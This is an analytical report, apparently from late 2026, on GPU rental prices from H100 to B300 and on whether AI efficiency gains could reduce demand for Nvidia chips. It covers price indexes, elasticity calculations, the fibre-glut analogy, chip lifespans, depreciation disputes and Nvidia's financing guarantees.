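Most chip rentals are under private contracts, so outsiders must estimate prices. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a monthly survey of more than 100 cloud companies, buyers and sellers. The firm takes the range of prices from the 25th to the 75th percentile and checks it against actual deals. It arranges some of those deals itself, which gives it good information but also a financial interest in a busy market.

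SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows a long decline in H100 rents before the recent rise. The rents are for one-year contracts, in dollars per GPU-hour.

| Period | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70 to $3.40 | $3.05 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90 to $2.10 | $2.00 |
| First and second quarters of 2025 | $1.80 to $2.10 | $1.95 |
| October 2025 | $1.45 to $1.95 | $1.70 |
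| January 2026 | $1.50 to $2.05 | $1.78 |
| March 2026 | $2.00 to $2.70 | $2.35 |
| April 2026 | $2.10 to $2.70 | $2.40 |

Rents barely moved in the months after DeepSeek's release. Most of the 44% fall to October 2025 had come earlier, as chipmakers caught up with the 2023 shortage. In June 2025 Amazon also cut its list prices for machines with older chips, by 44% for H100s and 33% for A100s. Most people in the market expected H100 rents to keep falling as the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived.

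Rents for H100s on one-year contracts rose 38% in five months. By March 2026 customers could hardly find H100s, H200s or B200s to rent for any length of time. Some renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier, and others split up their rented clusters and sublet the parts.

Many posted prices did not reflect this. SemiAnalysis's composite index, which averages prices from cloud companies, marketplaces and its own survey, fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.84 in October 2025, and was still $2.80 in March 2026. Companies that rent out chips on demand seldom change their list prices, so once they have sold out, those prices no longer reflect how many customers they turn away.

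### Rents up to November 2026

Spot rents for the B200 rose 28% between May and November 2026, according to Silicon Data figures in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Rents rose 22% on 12-month contracts and 14% on 24-month contracts, which suggests the market expected some of the shortage to ease. H100 and A100 rents rose much less than B200 rents.

H100 rents seem to have kept their spring gains. In mid-October an index of transactions at smaller cloud companies stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53 (EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)). Neither figure is directly comparable with SemiAnalysis's one-year contract rents. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100s advertised in July for between $1.38 and $12.29 an hour, depending on the seller.

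The main indexes use different kinds of price. Silicon Data (2025) launched its H100 index with 3.5 million prices from rental platforms, which it adjusts for differences between machines. AIMultiple takes the median of posted prices at 69 providers, according to the cloud marketplace Akash Network. Ornn uses the prices of completed transactions. Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, compares Ornn's and SemiAnalysis's figures for the B200.

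| Publisher | Kind of price | B200 rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| AIMultiple | Posted, on demand | $6.22 in August |
| SemiAnalysis | Weighted average of clouds and marketplaces | $5.52 in early September, $6.62 in early December |
| Ornn | Completed transactions | $6.38 in early September, $8.92 in early December |

Ornn's figures show the steepest increase over the year. *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks* (Tunguz, 2026) reports a rise from $2.31 to $4.95 between early March and late April. But *Decomposing the B200 curve* (2026), by the anonymous price-tracking site GPU Markets, shows the listed B200 price falling from about $6.66 in mid-March to $5.88 a month later. If both are roughly right, Ornn's early figures reflected a few unusually cheap deals, and part of the later rise was a return to normal prices.

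On 1 December 2026 S&P Global's commodity-price service, Platts, began publishing 16 daily prices for renting the H100, H200, B200 and B300. They cover on-demand rentals and rentals that the provider can interrupt, and Platts quotes each price per GPU-hour and per million output tokens (吳 (2026), in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*). A record of both prices would help economists see how an efficiency gain is split between the chip's owner and the user, but it will take time to build.

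Some rents began to fall in November. SpaceX cut its price for small groups of Blackwell GPUs from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what it charged large customers, according to a SemiAnalysis report relayed in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026). Anthropic decided not to renew its rental of about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below Ornn's current price. Ornn's index had fallen 24% for the B300 since mid-October, 16% for the H200 since 11 November, and 9% for the B200 since 8 November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply.

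The people who compile the indexes were less worried. Charlie Shiner of Ornn called the decline a one-time dip and linked it to new US limits on Chinese customers' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Finn Puklowski, who runs a small cloud company, estimated that the rules might return about one gigawatt of computing capacity to the market, enough to run roughly 480,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, but he did not expect a glut. But the B300's rent had been falling since mid-October, so the new limits may not explain all of its decline.

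Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied that prices were falling for installations of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer but rising for some tightly connected clusters (EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026)). Musk has an interest in high prices because SpaceX rents out GPUs. But even after the dip, Ornn's B200 price in early December was 40% higher than three months earlier.

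### Rising rents and the claim of a surplus

The 38% rise in H100 rents is strong evidence that there was no general surplus of GPUs in early 2026. Owners of surplus chips usually cut rents on the oldest ones until somebody takes them. The H100 was more than three years old by spring 2026, and newer chips could produce the same tokens for less money, so its rent should have fallen first if efficiency gains had already created a surplus.

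It is weaker evidence that efficiency caused the rise. When chip supply is fixed, greater efficiency raises rents only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1, but growth in the market can raise them at any elasticity. With both effects, rent changes in proportion to

(*A*/*K*)^(1/*ε*) × *e*^((*ε*−1)/*ε*),

where *A* is the size of the market at a given price, *K* the supply of chip-hours, *ε* the elasticity and *e* the output of one chip.

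Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, capacity would have grown 1.64-fold in the five months from October 2025 to March 2026, while efficiency would have grown 1.58-fold if it triples every year. This rough calculation treats the H100's rent as typical of all chips and assumes that users get the full benefit of the efficiency gain.

| Price elasticity | Growth in market size needed to explain the $2.35 rent | March rent without the efficiency gain |
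|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4-fold | $3.71 |
| 1 | 2.3-fold | $2.35 |
| 1.5 | 2.1-fold | $2.02 |

In every row, the market must have more than doubled in five months for reasons other than price. Efficiency held the rent down by more than a third in the first row and pushed it up in the last. Because the observed rent is $2.35 in both, it doesn't show which effect efficiency had. The long fall in rents before October 2025 is just as ambiguous, because efficiency was improving then too.

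### Agents, capital, shortages and hoarding

SemiAnalysis attributes much of the growth in demand to AI agents, especially Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, and to image and video generators. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in about a quarter. SemiAnalysis puts the return on AI tools at five to ten times their cost and calls the resulting demand "relatively inelastic (for now)". If that is right, customers bought more computing because AI had become more useful, and would have bought much of the extra computing at the old price. But cheaper computing also helped make AI more useful, because it helped laboratories build the better agents.

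New capital also increased demand. Anthropic, OpenAI and younger laboratories raised money and spent it on chips before customers had paid for the results. Nvidia supplied some of the finance. Tunguz (2026) calculates that the average time its customers took to pay rose from 45 to 60 days, which amounts to about $16 billion of extra credit at the July quarter's revenue. Nvidia also held $101 billion of equity in AI startups and smaller cloud companies that bought its chips. These sales depend partly on investors' confidence, which an efficiency gain might raise or lower.

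Shortages can raise rents even if demand stays the same. In early 2026, contract prices for server memory were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new installations. Chipmakers were also short of capacity at TSMC to make processors and package them with high-bandwidth memory. Each postponed installation left more customers competing for H100s already in use.

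Hoarding makes a shortage look worse than it is. Suppose the market has 100,000 GPUs and customers need 95,000. If each customer tries to hold 10% more than it needs, they will together seek 104,500, and some will find nothing to rent. If they later give up the extra, 5,000 GPUs will sit idle. In early 2026 customers kept their on-demand chips even after prices rose, and AI laboratories renewed their rentals of old clusters while they waited for new ones. Brokers told The Information that by late 2026 some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they did not need (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). That could explain some of November's fall in rents even if AI use did not drop.

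Separating these causes would require a group of similar companies that did not get the efficiency gains, and no such group exists. DeepSeek published its methods, so laboratories everywhere could adopt them within months. Chinese companies are a poor comparison because they had the same methods as everyone else, and export controls limited their supply of chips. Chip purchases did not collapse after either advance, but it remains unknown whether AI companies would have bought more or fewer chips if DeepSeek and Google had never found these savings.

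## How efficiency could still reduce demand for high-end GPUs

Chip sales have kept growing through two years of efficiency advances, but they could still fall if the low estimates of how strongly demand responds to price are right. AI companies could buy fewer high-end GPUs, spend less on them, or buy more of their chips from Nvidia's rivals. These changes don't always happen together. For example, if Nvidia shipped 10% fewer chips at a 30% higher average price, its revenue would rise 17%. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028, so its revenue may become a worse guide to how many chips it sells.

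### Saturation and the history of computer spending

Spending on computers fell from about 1% of US GDP in 2000 to about 0.6% in early 2025. In dollars, it rose from roughly $100 billion to $180 billion, which is little or no growth after inflation. Saturation therefore led to a long plateau rather than a collapse, but a similar plateau in GPU spending would hurt Nvidia, which has promised its suppliers $390 billion.

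Epoch AI describes how the same thing could happen to AI. Once nearly everyone has a good model for routine tasks, a method that halves the computing those tasks need would mostly reduce total computing. Nadella, who invoked Jevons in January 2025, now says models are capable enough for much everyday office work. In an essay of 6 December 2026, he advises companies to ask "how much intelligence the task is worth", according to Constantin (2026), in *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs*.

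Suppose routine tasks take 60 of every 100 units of chip time, and users would not run more of them at any price. A threefold efficiency gain cuts those 60 units to 20. To keep the total at 100, other tasks must go from 40 units to 80. Since each unit now produces three times as many tokens, those tasks must generate six times as many tokens as before. Such growth is possible in a young market, but it becomes harder with each further threefold gain.

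AI that does paid work differs from phones and personal computers because a company can run thousands of agents unattended, while a person can use only one phone at a time. Spending on AI chips already looks unlike the plateau in computer spending. Nvidia's data-centre sales are running at about $430 billion a year. If two-thirds of those chips went to the United States, they would cost about 0.9% of its GDP, more than all computing hardware did in early 2025. But computer spending also rose for 40 years before it levelled off, so a few years of growth can't rule out saturation. The amount of paid work is also limited, since a law firm has only so many contracts to check.

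*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* models electricity use by American AI data centres under fast and slow efficiency gains. If efficiency keeps improving quickly, electricity use stays low even as AI use grows. If the gains slow down, rising incomes push electricity use up. Changing the assumed price elasticity moved electricity use by no more than 5%, while raising the income elasticity from 2.5 to 3.5 increased it by about 150% by mid-century. These results depend largely on the model's assumptions, and the modellers themselves call the electricity levels in the fast-efficiency case implausibly low.

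### The optical-fibre glut

In the late 1990s telecom companies learned to send many signals down one optical fibre as different colours of light. A typical early system, from 1996, carried 16 colours at 2.5 billion bits a second each, or 40 billion in total. By 2001 equipment makers sold systems with 160 colours at 10 billion bits a second each, 40 times the capacity. Owners could often upgrade a cable already in the ground by changing the equipment attached to it.

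They kept laying new cable anyway, partly because many in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs found that traffic was doubling about once a year. At that rate, it would grow 32-fold in five years, which the better equipment could have handled without any new cable.

By 2002 carriers were using only a few percent of America's long-distance fibre, and the price of capacity on busy routes had fallen by about 90% in two years. Revenue at Corning, the largest fibre maker, fell by more than half between 2000 and 2002 while traffic kept doubling. Even if the price cut had caused all the fourfold growth in traffic over those two years, the price elasticity of demand would have been only 0.6. Most homes still had slow telephone modems, so they gained little from cheap long-distance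 capacity.

Software can raise the output of installed GPUs, much as new equipment raises the capacity of an old cable. Software gains may even be faster, since a 40-fold increase in cable capacity over five years is about 2.1-fold a year, while better algorithms reduce the computing power needed about threefold a year.

The comparison also fails because most of the fibre was idle, whereas operators have had trouble finding enough GPUs. In July 2026 Microsoft was still rationing chips between its Copilot assistant and its Azure cloud customers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*). The main sign against a shortage is the dip in chip rental prices in November.

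GPUs also lose value much faster than fibre, which lasts for decades and can sit unused until demand catches up. The rent for an A100 has fallen by about 18% a year, so one left idle for three years would lose nearly half of its hourly rental value. But a surplus of GPUs should clear sooner. If carriers were using 3% of their fibre and traffic doubled every year, they had room for about five years of growth. A 20% surplus of GPUs would last about eight months if demand for computing grew only 30% a year.

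Digitopoly argued in 2025 that if efficiency reduced GPU use at all, the fall would probably be small. But Nvidia's sales depend on how fast the stock of chips grows. If operators own 100 GPUs and need 150 next year, they buy 50. If an efficiency gain means they need only 120, they buy 20, so needing 20% fewer chips cuts their purchases by 60%.

### Small models on phones and laptops

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, an open model that runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, as much as many laptops have. It scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, the same score the much larger DeepSeek-R1 got seven months earlier.

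In *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues at Stanford tried to measure how much AI use could move to models that can run on a personal machine. They tested these models on about a million real questions from chats and reasoning tasks. The models could handle 71% of the questions in 2025, up from 23% in 2023.

However, 71% of questions accounts for a much smaller share of chip time, because the test left out long agent sessions. If 90 of every 100 jobs were chats of 2,000 tokens and the other ten were agent sessions of 5 million, moving every chat to laptops would remove only 0.4% of the tokens from data centres. If caching meant the chips didn't have to process 97% of the agents' tokens, the chats would make up about 11% of the remaining tokens.

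Agents are hard to move to a laptop. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 2,300 trillion operations to read a typical coding agent's prompt of 142,016 tokens. A laptop that manages 10 trillion operations a second would take almost four minutes to start answering. It also serves only one person, so it gets none of the savings from batching. But the user has already paid for the laptop, so the only extra cost is electricity.

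Running AI locally doesn't always mean buying less from Nvidia. 许 describes in *微软CEO纳德拉：AI时代护城河不在模型，而在公司独有的学习回路* how Microsoft is promoting "unmetered" AI on desktop machines, including workstations with Nvidia's GB300. A GPU that serves one person may be busy 10% of the time, while one in a data centre may be busy perhaps 70% of the time. At those rates, moving the work from data centres to such workstations could take seven times as many GPUs.

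Companies can also save chip time without moving work to their own machines. Constantin describes "decision engines", small classifiers that choose between set options in milliseconds. Microsoft and its customers use them to decide whether a request needs a large model. This could reduce the number of high-end GPUs needed for routine work, though the remaining hard requests probably take most of the chip time.

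Specialised inference chips, such as OpenAI's Jalapeño, mainly threaten Nvidia's market share. Buyers still need an accelerator, so total spending on AI chips may not fall.

### How long GPUs last

Better software can also keep old GPUs useful for longer. Cloud companies have typically retired Nvidia's data-centre GPUs after seven to nine years, according to *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026). Few break before then. One American supercomputing centre replaced 0.36% of its A100s and 0.82% of its H100s a year. A six-year-old A100 rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and costs about $0.40 an hour to run, so its owner has good reason to keep it.

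This reduces purchases less when the stock of GPUs is growing rapidly, because few chips are due for retirement compared with the number of new ones.

| Yearly growth in the number of GPUs in use | Fall in purchases if GPUs last eight years instead of five |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 3% |

Longer chip lifespans therefore matter little during a boom, but they would make a slump worse, because owners could delay replacing old chips just when they no longer needed extra ones.

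A shortage of electricity, however, may lead owners to replace older GPUs that still make money. An A100 that draws 0.4 kilowatts and rents for $1.30 an hour earns $3.25 an hour per kilowatt. A B200 draws about one kilowatt and recently rented for $6.62 an hour, so it earns about twice as much from the same power.

Investors disagree about how many years of use companies should assume for AI chips in their accounts. Depreciation spreads the cost of a chip over its expected life, so a $40,000 chip costs $10,000 a year over four years but $5,000 a year over eight. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, estimates that the big technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Nadella disagrees and said in November that software can keep old hardware productive for longer (Rajgopal, 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*).

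In early 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) doesn't treat this difference as evidence of manipulation, because companies with different replacement plans can reasonably expect different lives. Companies that assume too long a life also have to report the loss later, as Amazon did when it took charges of about $920 million on equipment it retired early.

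The physical evidence supports Cooper more than Burry, but Rajgopal points out that a working chip doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earned enough. Zeoli calculates that an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, would earn about $101,000 after running costs over six years. Half of that came in the first two years, when rents were very high.

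Later buyers are more exposed to falling rents. On Zeoli's figures, an H100 bought for the same price in mid-2025 would earn about $14,700 in its first year and $12,000 in each later year, paying for itself in 3.1 years. If efficiency gains halved the rent after the first year, payback would take 6.3 years, longer than most owners assume the chip will last. Buyers who expected that would order fewer GPUs, whatever depreciation schedule they used.

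### Borrowing, commitments and Nvidia's own guarantees

An AI provider's revenue falls when the extra tokens it sells don't make up for a lower price per token. Suppose a provider has revenue of $10 billion a year, has promised to pay $7 billion for computing and spends $2 billion on everything else. An efficiency gain then doubles the output of each chip, competition halves the token price, and customers buy 60% more tokens. The provider's revenue falls to $8 billion, and it needs 20% less computing. If it could cut its computing bill by the same 20%, it would make a profit of $0.4 billion. Because it has to pay the full $7 billion, it loses $1 billion.

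Long commitments keep chip purchases high at first and can make the later fall more abrupt. A provider keeps paying for chips it doesn't need until its contracts end or its investors stop funding it. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Amazon, for example, run into the 2030s.

Some of the richest buyers now raise outside money too. Alphabet borrowed about $85 billion in a year and planned to raise about $80 billion more by selling shares, according to *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？* (李, 2026). Smaller buyers are a greater risk, and Nvidia's sales to them are growing faster. secwatch.observer lists $47.5 billion of sales to AI clouds, industry and other firms in the October quarter, up 195% from a year earlier.

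Nvidia supports many of these purchases. By one Australian newspaper's count in August, it had guaranteed about $108.5 billion of loans to data-centre developers and promised about $56 billion to support land, power and buildings for newer cloud companies (cited in 许, 2026, *英伟达已是AI界“央行”？*). If those companies failed, Nvidia would lose their orders, might have to pay some of their debts, and would lose money on its shares in AI startups.

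Telecom equipment makers took similar risks during the fibre boom. By 2000 Lucent had committed about $8 billion to financing its customers, roughly a quarter of its annual revenue. Nvidia's guarantees and site support equal about half of its data-centre revenue over the past year, though these commitments differ from loans to buy equipment.

Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, acknowledged in August that some people would call this circular financing. She disagreed, arguing that the industry was going through a major change in computing. A better defence is that five companies, widely thought to be the largest cloud companies, owed 70% of the money customers had yet to pay Nvidia, and they have large profits from other businesses. If Nvidia had to pay the whole $165 billion itself, that would take about two and a half quarters of profit at the latest rate, but its profits would be much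 lower in a slump severe enough to trigger all those payments.

Higher interest rates or disappointing products could start such a slump without any gain in efficiency, and Nadella himself has said that the boom will end badly if AI doesn't raise GDP. An efficiency gain would make the slump worse by letting the surviving companies serve their customers with fewer chips.

### The accounting inquiry

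In November 2026 news organisations reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was examining Nvidia's accounting. The inquiry is not itself evidence of wrongdoing. According to *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026), it was a civil inquiry at an early stage, and reporters couldn't establish which accounting issues it covered.

The accounting inquiry into Nvidia could matter here because the company's revenue is one of the main measures of demand for GPUs. Coverage of the inquiry highlights a change in how Nvidia reports its customers' locations. It now uses their headquarters instead of their billing addresses, which removed Singapore from its figures after revenue booked there had reached $104 billion. The change makes it harder to see where demand comes from but doesn't alter total revenue. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces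 accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* notes that it is unclear whether the inquiry concerns this change.

Nothing in these reports shows that Nvidia overstated its sales. Its shares fell 14% on the day Reuters reported the accounting inquiry, soon after its chief executive had resigned. The fall reflects investors' fears about the company and is weak evidence of how many chips customers want. It could affect demand indirectly if it made lenders less willing to rely on Nvidia's guarantees.

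### Signs of a fall in units, dollars or share

| Cause | What would fall first | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Growth in units | Token use barely rises after a general price cut, although chips are easy to rent |
| Overbuilding | Units and dollars together | Rents fall on long contracts too, and owners switch off chips whose rent no longer covers running costs |
| Small models | Units in data centres | Chip-hours spent on chat fall while people chat more |
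| Specialised chips | Nvidia's share | Cloud companies keep spending more on chips but Nvidia's revenue stops growing |
| Longer chip lives | Replacement purchases | Owners keep old chips even when new ones and the power to run them are available |
| Financial trouble | Sales to smaller clouds | Customers pay late, cancel orders or call on Nvidia's guarantees |

People looking for these signs could easily misread Nvidia's next results. The company forecasts revenue of $130 billion, 12% more than in the October quarter, but the new quarter has an extra week, so revenue per week would grow only 4%, compared with 20% in the quarter before. Nvidia's forecasts tend to be cautious, and if it beat this one by as much as it beat the last, weekly revenue would grow about 12%. Even a real slowdown could come from a shortage of parts, so outsiders would also need to know whether GPU rents were falling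 and whether customers were still waiting for chips.
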